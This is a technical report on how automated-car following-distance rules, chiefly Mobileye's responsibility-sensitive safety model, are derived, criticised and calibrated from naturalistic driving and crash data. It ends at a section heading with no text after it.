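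Instrumented cars measure their own motion well but measure the motion of other vehicles less reliably. When Olleja studied 38 near-crashes from SHRP 2 in which another car cut in, the radar's field of view was too narrow to capture that car's sideways movement. Analysts had to mark its position by hand on the video, which glare, poor light or compression sometimes made difficult.

Many ordinary cars have event data recorders, which save the last few seconds before a crash. Many of these recorders log speed only one to five times a second, as Olleja and colleagues note, so the moment of impact is uncertain by 0.2 to 1 second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this makes the distance between the cars uncertain by 2 to 10 metres.

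### How an event gets its label

People can't watch a million hours of video, so software searches it for signs of trouble, such as harsh braking or another vehicle coming unusually close. In many studies, drivers can also press a button to flag an event. Trained reviewers then watch the clips and classify each as a crash, a near-crash or neither.

This process is more likely to find a dangerous moment if somebody noticed it. If a driver looking at a phone drifts within a few centimetres of a cyclist and neither of them reacts, there is no harsh braking for the software to detect, and the event may stay in the dataset as ordinary driving.

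Counts of the same events also vary. TRB gives 1,541 crashes for SHRP 2, while Goodall's source had 1,148. Much of the difference probably comes from how each count treats minor contacts, such as a tyre hitting a kerb.

Studies define the start of a lane change differently. The study of cut-ins around Waymo's cars measures the gap when the centre of the other car crosses a set line. Olleja and his co-workers count a lane change as starting when a car reaches a sideways speed of 0.15 m/s, or when it is moving towards the lane marking and is within 5 cm of it. Their definition detects lane changes earlier but also includes some cars that are only drifting, since sideways speeds of up to 0.17 m/s are common in ordinary lane-keeping. If one definition puts the start 1.5 seconds earlier than another and the gap is closing at 4 m/s, the earlier measurement will be 6 metres longer for the same manoeuvre.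 A rule about acceptable gaps therefore has to use the same definition as the data it is based on.

### Glances and close following

Drone recordings can't show where drivers are looking, but SHRP 2's face video and the driver-monitoring cameras in many new cars can. Even then, a driver may look straight at a hazard without noticing it.

Gaze is important for interpreting headways, because close following would be easier to defend if people who did it kept their eyes on the road. Olleja and his co-workers tested this with 53 hours of steady following by about 50 of Volvo's hired drivers. They used counterfactual simulation, which replays an event with one driver's actions replaced. They started with 174 computer-generated rear-end crashes in which the car ahead brakes. For each headway, they replaced the following driver's original response with a glance away from the road, followed by a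 normal reaction time and braking. They repeated this for glances of every recorded length, weighted the results by how common each length was, and calculated how often the cars collided.

Drivers took slightly more care when they followed closely. At a headway of 0.7 s (21 metres at 30 m/s), their crash risk was about 25% lower than it would have been with the glance habits they had at 3.1 s, but it was still much higher than at longer headways.

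Drivers responded much more to closing speed. In a related analysis, they seldom started to look away once time to collision (TTC) fell below roughly three to five seconds. When a driver follows another car at a steady distance, TTC is very long or undefined. Drivers seem to treat this as safe, even though they would have little time to respond if the car ahead braked hard.

A short headway in the recordings is poor evidence that the driver had judged it safe and was watching carefully. The same headway also can't be applied directly to an automated car, because it is less dangerous for a system that never looks away. The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers couldn't tell who was driving in each recording and had little data at the shortest headways, so a few people may account for much of the result there.

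### Too few crashes to study

The SHRP 2 volunteers drove for a combined 3,958 years, and Olleja and colleagues report that the study captured 125 rear-end crashes, or one per 32 years of driving and one per 280,000 miles. The vehicles in highD covered a total of about 29,000 miles (110,000 vehicles × 420 m). At the SHRP 2 rate, a dataset of that size would contain an average of 0.1 rear-end crashes.

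Analysts often study near-crashes instead of crashes. The argument is that the two can begin the same way and differ only in whether somebody braked half a second sooner. Near-crashes are also more common and come with full recordings of what everyone did.

The argument against substituting near-crashes for crashes is that a near-crash requires somebody to respond in time. Near-crash data will therefore under-represent crashes in which a driver was asleep or looked away for several seconds, and these can be among the worst. Olleja accepts near-crashes as substitutes only with careful sampling and validation, and only within one type of event. For example, a near-crash between two cars in a queue gives little information about how drivers run into stationary traffic.

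### Turning safe driving into crashes

Another approach is to take an event that ended safely and remove the action that prevented a crash. Olleja and colleagues did this with 378 episodes from highD and 131 near-crashes from SHRP 2. In each one, the car ahead had braked. Once that car's deceleration reached 1 m/s², they held the following car at a constant speed until it hit the car ahead, as if its driver had fallen asleep.

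They compared the results with 134 real motorway crashes from GIDAS, a German project whose investigators reconstruct crashes in detail. They then added two simulated versions of automatic emergency braking to all three sets. The basic version braked just before it would have been too late to avoid a crash by braking. The other did not brake while the driver could still have steered comfortably around the car ahead.

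| Source of crashes | Speed difference of 10 km/h or less at the start | Avoided by basic braking | Avoided by later braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crashes (GIDAS) | 13% | 84% | 75% |
| Near-crashes (SHRP 2) | 75% | 91% | 85% |
| Everyday driving (highD) | 89% | 97% | 89% |

The artificial crashes were much milder than the real ones. In more than half of the real crashes, the car ahead hadn't braked, and the driver behind had approached a slow or stationary vehicle at speed. The method couldn't produce such crashes because it started from episodes where one car followed another and the front car braked. A developer who tested the basic system only on highD would expect it to miss 3% of crashes, but it missed 16% of the real ones.

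Part of the difference arises because GIDAS includes a crash only if investigators suspect that somebody was hurt. Adding minor bumps would bring the real crashes closer in severity to the artificial ones. On the other hand, the driver in the artificial crashes never reacts, which is already close to the worst case. More realistic drivers, who look away for a while and then brake, would have made those crashes even milder.

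In crashes generated from near-crashes, the time between the car ahead braking and the impact was similar to that in real crashes. In those generated from highD, it was much longer. All three datasets ranked the two braking systems in the same order. Olleja and colleagues concluded that near-crashes could supplement real crash data when engineers compare systems. However, in *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, Olleja (2024) hoped the findings would discourage people from generating crashes from either near-crashes or highD. The results seem to support using near-crashes to decide which of two systems is better, but not to predict how many injuries either would prevent.

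### Extrapolating from close calls

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often events more extreme than any on record will happen. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Traffic researchers fit a curve to the most dangerous encounters they have recorded and extend it to the point where the vehicles would touch.

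Suppose cameras record 100,000 encounters and note the lowest TTC in each. None ends in a crash, but 200 fall below 1.5 s. The theory says that, beyond a high enough threshold, the remaining values approximately follow a known family of curves. The probability that one of those 200 encounters goes all the way to zero is then

(1 + 1.5ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ describes how spread out the values below the threshold are, and ξ describes how quickly the tail of the curve dies away. The analyst estimates both from the 200 encounters.

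If σ is 0.3 s and ξ is −0.1, the probability is about 0.001, which gives one crash per 512,000 encounters. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−1.5/σ) and the rate is one per 74,000. If ξ is −0.2, the curve ends exactly at zero, so the model predicts no crashes. With only 200 values, a 95% confidence interval for ξ around −0.1 would include both 0 and −0.2, so all three crash rates would be consistent with the data.

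More data would narrow that range but wouldn't justify the assumption that crashes are the far end of the same curve. Falling asleep and hitting a stationary lorry isn't a more extreme form of following too closely. If the recordings contain no sleeping drivers, the curve has no information about them. Olleja thinks the theory may help to find critical events in ordinary driving, particularly when combined with machine learning, but notes that researchers haven't yet explored using it to generate realistic crashes.

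### How well distance and TTC pick out crashes

In October 2026 the European Commission presented an analysis of SHRP 2 to a United Nations working group on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues vehicle regulation documents, summarises the results. The dataset contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, nearly twice as many near-crashes as in TRB's count. The analysts tested how well simple measures distinguished crashes from normal driving. Distance headway, the gap in metres to the vehicle ahead, did this better than TTC, with an area under the curve of 0.883 compared with 0.832.

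The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen crash will score as more dangerous than a randomly chosen sample of normal driving. For the distance measure, that probability is about 0.88. A measure no better than chance would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

These are good scores, and they are some of the evidence a regulator needs before using following distance as a leading measure of safety. But they don't provide a limit, because the area under the curve averages over every possible limit. A stricter limit catches more crashes but also flags more harmless driving.

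Because crashes are rare, this trade-off is worse than the scores suggest. A measure that scores 0.88 might, at one possible limit, catch 80% of crashes and wrongly flag 20% of normal driving. If one sample in 10,000 leads to a crash, the measure would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every crash it caught. Changing the limit changes this ratio, but somebody still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

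The timing of the measurement also matters. Half a second before a rear-end crash, the two cars will be close together, so distance will separate crashes from normal driving very well, but by then it is almost too late to prevent the crash. Distance measured five seconds earlier would be more useful for a following-distance rule, though it would probably separate the two less well. A limit in metres would also have to change with speed, since 12 metres is a normal gap in a slow queue and a dangerous one at 108 km/h.

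## Writing a following-distance rule: responsibility-sensitive safety

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) calculates the minimum following distance from how quickly the two cars can stop, so the minimum changes with speed. It also applies this idea to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote the rules for Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because they thought test miles could never prove an automated car safe. They put the human death rate at about one per million hours of driving and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Confirming that would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would mean starting again. They aimed for a car that never causes a crash. They thought it pointless to require that a car never be in one,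 since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from driving into it.

### Deriving the distance

Suppose a car travelling at speed v_r follows one travelling at v_f, and the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car doesn't react for a response time ρ, during which, in the worst case, it accelerates at a_max. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops.

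1. During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ², and its speed rises to v_r + ρ·a_max.
2. Braking from that speed to a stop takes at most another (v_r + ρ·a_max)²/(2·b_min).
3. The front car covers at least v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops.

The gap at the start has to make up the difference:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

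With both cars travelling at 30 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a_max = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 15.25 m before it brakes and 120.1 m while braking. The front car stops in 56.25 m, so the required gap is about 79 m. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Required gap | Time headway |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| Rear car doesn't speed up before braking | 71 m | 2.4 s |
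| Response time of 1 s | 103 m | 3.4 s |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m | 3.0 s |
| Front car may stop instantly | 135 m | 4.5 s |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or harder | 19 m | 0.6 s |

Doubling b_min cuts the gap by three quarters, from a distance that would look overcautious on most motorways to one that would look like tailgating. The gap therefore depends mostly on the braking assumptions. Choosing b_min commits the automated car to braking that hard, but b_max is a guess because it describes someone else's car.

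The required headway also changes with speed. At 15 m/s, the first set of assumptions gives a following distance of 26 m, or a headway of 1.7 s, so a fixed headway such as two seconds would be too long in town and too short on the motorway.

The formula compares where the two cars come to rest. This is enough if the front car may brake harder than the rear one, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or at the end. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s and able to brake at 8 m/s² comes up behind a lorry doing 25 m/s that can manage only 4 m/s². The car would stop in 75 m and the lorry in 78 m, so the formula requires no gap. But the car would still be going faster than the lorry for the first two seconds of its braking, so it needs a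 gap of about 11 m to avoid a collision. Koopman and his co-authors added a second calculation for these cases. The original proof was not wrong, because it explicitly assumed that b_min was smaller than b_max, but a developer who used the formula without that condition could set too short a gap.

### What the car has to do

Under RSS, a situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below d. The car must then make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate faster than a_max. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

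A car can correct a short gap without braking hard if it acts early, because slowing down reduces the required gap as well as increasing the actual one. At 30 m/s, a car that is one metre short of the required gap can correct this by slowing by about 0.12 m/s.

The sideways rule has the same structure. It assumes that two cars side by side both accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake until neither is moving sideways, and it requires a small margin to remain between them. With a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², two cars holding their lanes need a gap of about 6 cm plus the margin. If one is moving towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.3 m plus the margin. Cars always wander a little within their lanes, so RSS ignores sideways movements smaller than the margin.

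Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both along the road and across it. If they were side by side and one moved over, the response is to stop moving sideways. If they were already in line and the gap closed, the rear car brakes.

In the cut-in from the start of this report, a car moves in 12 m ahead of another travelling at 30 m/s. Under RSS, the car that cut in is to blame, because the distance along the road was already unsafe when it moved across. The car behind still has to restore the gap, and Mobileye says in *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* that it should do this by braking moderately. If the car that cut in also holds 30 m/s and the car behind slows at 1 m/s², the gap is safe again after a little over six seconds, under the first set of assumptions. At the human average of 0.12 m/s² from Lu and colleagues' recordings, it would take nearly half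 a minute.

### The five rules

Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) puts the whole system into five rules, which in plain words are:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other people give you, which you can't simply take.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do it.

The distance formulas cover the first two rules. Under the third, the car with priority may carry on if the other car can still stop before entering its path. If the other car can no longer stop in time and will reach the crossing point first, the car with priority must treat it like a car in front and leave room to brake. Even with a green light, an automated car must therefore not drive into somebody stuck in the junction. The car that crashed in Liu and colleagues' simulated roundabouts would have broken this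 rule if it had room to stop.

The fourth rule needs the most judgement. A car pulling out past a building can't rule out that the building hides another vehicle approaching at 200 km/h, but it would never pull out if it had to allow for that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let it assume a maximum speed for anything hidden, depending on the road and on who has priority. They also let it assume limits on what a hidden pedestrian will do. These limits can vary from place to place, so someone has to set them street by street. Mobileye says, for example, that on a main road, but not near a school, a car could reasonably assume that a hidden pedestrian won't step straight out.

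The fifth rule applies when another road user has failed to respond properly. The car predicts that they will continue as they are, and looks for a way to avoid a collision by braking or steering. The manoeuvre must not break the car's obligations to anyone else on the road.

### What the proof guarantees

The proof goes from one safe moment to the next. The gap is safe when the car sets off. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the stopping calculation shows that a car making the proper response won't hit the one in front before it has either restored the gap or stopped. If it has stopped, it may not set off again until the gap is safe. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe during the journey.

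If its assumptions hold, RSS guarantees that an automated car that follows the rules won't cause a crash, as RSS defines "cause". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if every road user followed the rules there would be no collisions, a result they call "utopia".

Later work has checked parts of this more strictly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, to show that the following-distance rule prevents collisions. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) added delays to the model and found that two cars may identify different moments as the start of the danger. It still proved that a car following the policy would not be responsible.

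A developer can use this result without proving anything about the main driving software, which can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an arrangement in which the main software drives until the RSS condition fails. A simple backup controller then makes the proper response and hands control back once the gap is comfortably safe.

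The guarantee doesn't cover several things that cause crashes:

- The sensors may be wrong. If they overestimate the front car's speed by 2 m/s in the worked example, the formula gives 71 m instead of 79 m. If they miss the car altogether, it gives nothing.
- The car may not manage b_min because of ice, worn tyres or hot brakes.
- The front car may slow down faster than b_max, for instance by hitting something.
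- Other people may drive into a car that is behaving properly.

A crash can also happen without either of the colliding drivers being responsible. Suppose an automated car follows another at a safe distance, and the leading car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary car. Under RSS, the automated car may assume that the leading driver is also keeping a safe distance. If it can't stop or swerve in time, it hits the stationary car without having broken a rule. The leading driver did break one, by not keeping a safe distance, but isn't involved in the collision.

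Testing has to show that the software implements the model, that the sensors measure distances well enough, and that the assumed braking is realistic. Mobileye argues that only the first is necessary because the model is provably correct, but this seems too strong, since the proof doesn't establish the other two. The original paper deals with sensing errors separately and statistically, using roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

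### From parameters to a standard

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors wanted regulators to set the parameters, because these determine what a driver may assume about other road users. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, has published a standard, IEEE 2846, that lists the assumptions without setting values for them. It applies to any "safety-related model", of which RSS is one example.

For common situations, the standard names the quantities that a developer must set limits on. IEEE's overview of the standard (2022) includes the examples below.

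| Situation | What the developer must assume about the other road user |
|---|---|
| Following someone | How hard they might brake |
| Driving with someone behind | How hard they might accelerate, how weakly they might brake and how slowly they might respond |
| Driving alongside someone | How fast they might move sideways, how quickly that could increase and how slowly they might respond |
| Approaching a pedestrian who is crossing | How fast they might walk or run, how quickly they might turn and how slowly they might respond |

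Each limit has to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and happening at a "credible or measurable" rate. This definition allows a wide range of limits. A literature review published with the standard found maximum pedestrian speeds from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for people running across a junction, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter in history. Both speeds are technically possible, but a car that allowed for the higher one at every kerb would have to drive very slowly.

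Regulators had fixed very few of these numbers when the standard came out, and IEEE found two. A United Nations rule on automated lane-keeping treated any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and German rules let a car assume that vehicles ahead would brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using the German figure would raise the gap in the worked example from 79 m to 90 m.

IEEE still lists the 2022 edition as active. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds situations and kinds of road user. According to IEEE (2026), it was on sale as an approved draft in May 2026, with the formal version due that summer. A separate guide, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025 and explains how to choose and check values for the assumptions. The eight companies with active votes in the working group include Nvidia, Waymo and Zoox but not Mobileye.

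The overview presents IEEE 2846 as the only standard in its field that provides a framework for acceptable risk. But IEEE states that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee a safe system. A developer could comply by writing down a limit for everything on the list, even if those limits were bad.

### Nvidia's version

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar model from the chip company Nvidia. The model gives every road user a "claimed set", which is all the space they might occupy over the next few seconds if they brake at any rate between an agreed minimum and the hardest they can manage. Everyone must act before their claimed set overlaps with anyone else's. Once they brake, the sets stop growing, so the cars never collide.

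For one car following another, Nvidia's rule gives much the same answer as RSS, except that it leaves out the response time. With the braking figures from the worked example, it requires 56 m, and RSS adds another 23 m for the response time. Nvidia leaves each vehicle to allow for its own delay.

The models differ more in how they treat steering. RSS treats the distance along the road and the distance across it separately, and requires at least one to be safe. Nistér and his co-authors argue that this would stop a car from edging into a congested lane, where it has to move partly in front of another car before it is a safe distance from it in either direction. Their model calculates both distances together and allows the manoeuvre. A car that can't merge this way may miss its exit.

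Mobileye objected to the new model and, in *Innovation Requires Originality*, accused Nvidia, a competitor, of imitating its work.

### Caution and road capacity

The most obvious objection to RSS is that it requires too much room. The 79 m in the worked example is close to official advice, since Mobileye notes that new drivers learn to leave two to three seconds, or 60 to 90 m at that speed. But Beale and Ali's recordings show that many people follow much more closely than that.

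Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors seem to agree that 79 m would be impractical. When they discuss hidden stationary cars, they reject a rule requiring a gap of 45 m at 30 m/s because drivers commonly leave much less. For their own formula to give 45 m in the worked example, the automated car would have to commit to braking at about 5.6 m/s².

Other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap. Each time one does, the car has to drop back to open another, which may annoy the people behind it.

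The following distance also affects how many cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 m long and travels at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,300 cars an hour with 79 m gaps, about 2,200 with 1.5 s gaps, and about 4,500 with 19 m gaps. Compared with 1.5 s gaps, RSS could therefore reduce a motorway's capacity by 40% or double it, depending mostly on b_min. Real traffic is more complicated because cars merge and change speed.

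Mobileye mainly replies that the parameters control the trade-off and that regulators can choose sensible values. An automated car can also respond faster than a person and brake more effectively, which justifies a higher b_min. A precise limit also lets a car drive more assertively than it could with only general caution to guide it. When it changes lanes, for example, it only has to leave the vehicles behind enough room to respond, rather than a gap so large that none of them needs to slow down.

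This is a good answer to the objection that RSS is always too cautious. But the higher b_min has a drawback, because a car following at 19 m must be ready to brake at 8 m/s² whenever the car ahead does. The car behind it may have a human driver who reacts more slowly and follows at a typical human distance. Under RSS, that driver would be at fault for running into the back of the automated car.

### Blame and harm

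That example points to a deeper objection. RSS limits the crashes a car is to blame for, while the public mostly cares about preventing injuries. These goals usually align, but not always.

In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian waits at a crossing on red while a car approaches on green. The car may assume the pedestrian will stay put. If the pedestrian steps out while there is still room to stop, the car must brake. If they step out too late for the car to stop and it hits them, the car isn't responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the car can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". Many careful drivers would slow down if the pedestrian were a small child or obviously drunk, and at a lower speed they might avoid the crash or make it less serious.

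Mobileye replies that RSS isn't a theory of legal fault and often requires more than the law does. The car has to brake for people who run red lights, and the fifth rule makes it try to avoid crashes that somebody else has started. Mobileye also accepts that RSS may put all the blame on a car that had priority at a junction and could have stopped but didn't, although most people would also blame the driver who pulled out. It says the model is deliberately strict with the automated car and should never clear that car of blame when a person would hold it responsible.

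These replies answer the objection that RSS allows a car to hit anyone who breaks the rules. They don't fully answer the crossing example, because the fifth rule applies only once the danger has begun, and by then the car may be going too fast to avoid a collision. A regulator could address this by setting stricter assumptions near children, as Mobileye suggests for schools. The car would then need to recognise a child, and somebody would have to decide how much slower it should go.

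Mobileye also tried to show that RSS agrees with human judgement by applying it to 37 types of situation that lead to crashes, taken from American government research, which together account for about 99.4% of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. This is good evidence that the rules apply to most crashes, but not that they would prevent 99.4% of crashes.

### Roads and brakes that vary

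Koopman, Osyk and Weast accept the physics of RSS but doubt that a car can determine the values the model requires. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye and paid for the research, so the criticism comes from people who wanted the model to work.

Braking depends on the grip between the tyres and the road, which varies from one metre to the next. A car brakes less strongly downhill, and also in a bend, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn. Its brakes may be hot, wet or worn, and the car in front may have better tyres than usual. On a snowy road, the car in front might brake on a strip that traffic has cleared while the car behind is slightly to one side, on ice.

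A cautious developer could assume the worst about all of this, but the distances soon become absurd. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second:

| Braking of the car behind | Car ahead brakes at up to 0.3 g | Car ahead brakes at up to 1 g |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.05 g (ice) | 621 m | 695 m |
| At least 0.3 g | 26 m | 100 m |
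| At least 0.6 g | 2 m | 41 m |

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². People won't accept a car that stays 695 m behind the vehicle ahead on a dry summer day in case there is ice.

The original RSS paper had suggested using different parameters for wet or icy roads. Koopman and his co-authors develop this into a method that divides the operational design domain into many small parts, such as flat dry motorway or a steep hill with possible ice, and calculates the worst case within each. The proof then holds inside each part, but the car needs a separate system to work out which part it is in. That system can use clues such as the temperature, the forecast or a bridge ahead, and it can test the brakes now and then.

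This makes the distances practical and puts the uncertainty in one place where engineers can study it, but doesn't remove it. A car that fails to detect the ice needs 695 m but will follow at 41 m, the distance proven safe for a dry road.

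## Setting the rule's parameters from recorded driving

The RSS formula needs four numbers: the rear car's response time (ρ), acceleration (a_max) and braking (b_min), and the front car's braking (b_max). The simplest way to set them is to pick values that seem reasonable. Intel did this for its RSS software, as its *Parameter Discussion* explains. The company took two seconds as a "common sense" response time for human drivers and allowed the automated car one second. Its braking figures of 4 and 8 m/s² come from a rule of thumb in German driving schools.

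With these values, and the 3.5 m/s² that Intel allows for acceleration, a car at 30 m/s has to stay 116 m behind the car ahead. Intel warns that a big difference between the two braking figures makes a car too defensive for dense traffic. But it notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², so 8 m/s² isn't a particularly cautious assumption about the car ahead.

Several research groups have tried to get the numbers from recorded driving instead.

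### Fitting the formula in Los Angeles

Fitting RSS to recordings takes five steps:

1. Choose events in which one car follows another, with both speeds and the gap known at each moment.
2. Label each event safe or safety-critical.
3. Define a loss, which is a single number for how far the RSS distances are from the recorded gaps.
4. Search within fixed bounds for the parameters that make the loss smallest.
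5. Test the result on events that played no part in the search.

Huang, Elli and colleagues did most of this work at Arizona State University and Intel, and described it in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021). Elli's slides, *AV Safety Metrics*, give the details. The researchers used three hours of drone recordings of over 30,000 vehicles at two places on Los Angeles freeways. They labelled car-following as safety-critical when a car braked at 4 m/s² or harder, which happened in 0.15% of cases. Their loss function was the absolute difference between the RSS distance and the recorded gap, summed over every vehicle and moment.

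Because there were so few critical events, the researchers ran two separate fits, using each group of events to constrain the fit to the other. One fit matched the RSS distance to the gaps in safe events while keeping it at least as long as the gaps in critical events. The other matched it to the gaps in critical events while keeping it no longer than the gaps in safe events. The researchers searched for the parameters with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random sets of parameters, keeps the ones with the lowest loss, mixes and alters them, and repeats.

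*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the values from both fits. The table shows the gap each set requires when both cars travel at 30 m/s.

| Values | ρ (s) | a_max (m/s²) | b_min (m/s²) | b_max (m/s²) | Gap | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| Intel's choice | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 116 m | 3.9 s |
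| Los Angeles, safe events | 1.92 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 119 m | 4.0 s |
| Los Angeles, critical events | 0.12 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 6 m | 0.2 s |

The same recordings and formula give a following distance of either 119 m or 6 m. The longer distance is roughly how far back people stay when nothing is wrong, and the shorter one is roughly how close they are when somebody is braking hard. A sensible minimum is presumably between the two, but the recordings don't show where.

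The labels are part of the problem because they classify a tailgater who never has to brake hard as safe, and a driver who brakes firmly for someone else's mistake as critical. Taken literally, the condition on the second fit means that the closest tailgater in the safe group limits how strict the rule can be.

Elli tested the first fit on the complete dataset, which includes the events used to find the values. Since the recordings came from two places, the researchers could have fitted the formula to the recordings from one place and tested it on those from the other. Elli lists tests on other datasets as future work.

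### A human response time in an automated car

A response time of 1.92 s looks plausible for a person and close to Intel's guess. Using it in the worked example, with all other values unchanged, raises the gap from 79 m to about 148 m, a headway of 4.9 s. Few drivers would leave that much room on a busy motorway.

That is also longer than the 119 m from the Los Angeles fit, because the fit combines its long response time with the assumption that both cars brake equally hard. The 1.92 s response time is the value that, together with the other three parameters, brings the formula closest to the recorded gaps. It is not a measurement of how quickly these drivers reacted, so using it on its own makes little sense.

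Elli then replaced 1.92 s with 0.5 s, an assumed response time for an automated car. A computer should respond faster than a person because it doesn't have to look up, notice the brake lights and move a foot. The required gap falls to 28 m, a headway of 0.9 s. This gap depends heavily on the assumed response time, and would be 58 m with Intel's one second.

The other three values still come from Los Angeles drivers. Only b_max has to describe another driver's car, so the developer could set the other two from what the automated car can do.

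Ordinary traffic is a poor source for measuring b_max because people rarely brake as hard as they can. From the highD recordings of German motorways, Singh and colleagues took 4.4 m/s² as the maximum for cars and 3.2 m/s² for trucks. The worked example requires 33 m if b_max is 4.4 m/s², but 98 m if it is the 12 m/s² that Intel says modern cars can reach. If an analyst sets b_max to the hardest braking recorded on a calm road, the rule will fail in an emergency, and testing it on the same recordings will not reveal the problem.

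### How often people break the rule

Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, measured how many drivers keep a safe distance, using the NGSIM recordings of the US 101 freeway and Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles. Their formula is more lenient than RSS as people usually apply it. It assumes that both cars brake at 8 m/s² and that the rear car holds its speed until it reacts. With a human reaction time of two seconds, it requires a 60 m gap at 30 m/s.

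Even so, the gap was too short 61% of the time on the freeway and 52% on the boulevard. These figures exclude cars following at more than five times the safe distance. On the freeway, 79% of gaps were too short just after another car had merged in front.

Althoff and Lösch then assumed that automated cars drove exactly as these people had, but reacted in 0.3 s. The share of unsafe gaps fell to 1% on the freeway (14% just after a merge) and 3% on the boulevard. They concluded that automated cars could keep a safe distance and still fit in with traffic.

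This is good evidence that reaction time matters a great deal, but the conclusion also depends on the two cars having equally good brakes. At 30 m/s, a reaction time of 0.3 s gives a safe gap of 9 m when both cars brake equally hard, but 17 m if the rear car can manage only 7 m/s² and the front car manages 8. The study used one braking figure for every vehicle because tyre grip varies little between makes on the same dry road. This seems reasonable for an average car, but less so for a worst case.

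If recordings show that most drivers break a rule, the rule may be too strict, since nearly all of these drivers got home safely. Or most drivers may be relying on the car ahead not to brake hard, and it usually doesn't. The recordings are consistent with both explanations, but choosing parameters that minimise the difference from recorded gaps assumes the first.

### When the data approve themselves

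Ahn and Kim, in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, show where this can lead. They trained a neural network on highD to learn how the cars' movements were related, and then had a second program search for a simple formula that described what the network had learned. The result was

d = (v_r² + v_f + a_r + v_r) / (2·v_f)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and a_r is the rear car's acceleration. Their published distances match the formula if the speeds are in km/h and the answer is in metres.

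They checked their formula against the same accident-free recordings. With the values they chose for it, RSS required 10 to 30 m more distance than drivers had left, while their formula required 0 to 10 m more. They concluded that both were safe and that theirs was better for traffic.

The check could hardly have failed, because highD contains no collisions, as Singh and colleagues note. A rule requiring half the distance would also have passed. The formula was fitted to drivers who didn't crash, so its agreement with those drivers shows only that the fit worked.

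When both cars are travelling at v km/h, the formula gives a gap of v/2 + 1 metres, or 61 m at 120 km/h. Intel describes a gap in metres of half the speed in km/h as common practice in Germany, so the network and the search program seem to have reproduced that custom to within a metre. It may well be a good custom, but its safety depends on reaction times and brakes, and the formula includes neither.

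Outside the conditions in the recordings, the formula gives strange results. As the front car's speed approaches zero, the required distance grows without limit, so a car could never join a stationary queue without breaking the rule. When a car doing 120 km/h comes up behind one doing 80 km/h, the formula requires only 91 m, compared with 134 m for RSS, even though this is one of the situations where a driver most needs the room.

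Copying human following distances is reasonable when the aim is to predict what people will do. *SafeCast* (2025) describes a system that forecasts the movements of other road users. It estimates acceleration and braking limits from recorded traffic in each type of scene, partly to reflect different "risk tolerances". Such a system should predict tailgating where drivers tailgate. But using the same numbers as limits for the automated car itself would be a mistake, because the car would then follow too closely wherever local drivers do.

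*ScenePilot* (2026) instead uses RSS to create dangerous simulated situations for testing driving software. Its designers wanted situations that a car could physically escape but the software might not. They found the usual RSS distances too conservative for this and replaced them with distances based on the limits of physics. These distances suit a search for hard tests, but a car that used them in traffic would have no safety margin.

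### Loosening the rule in Shanghai

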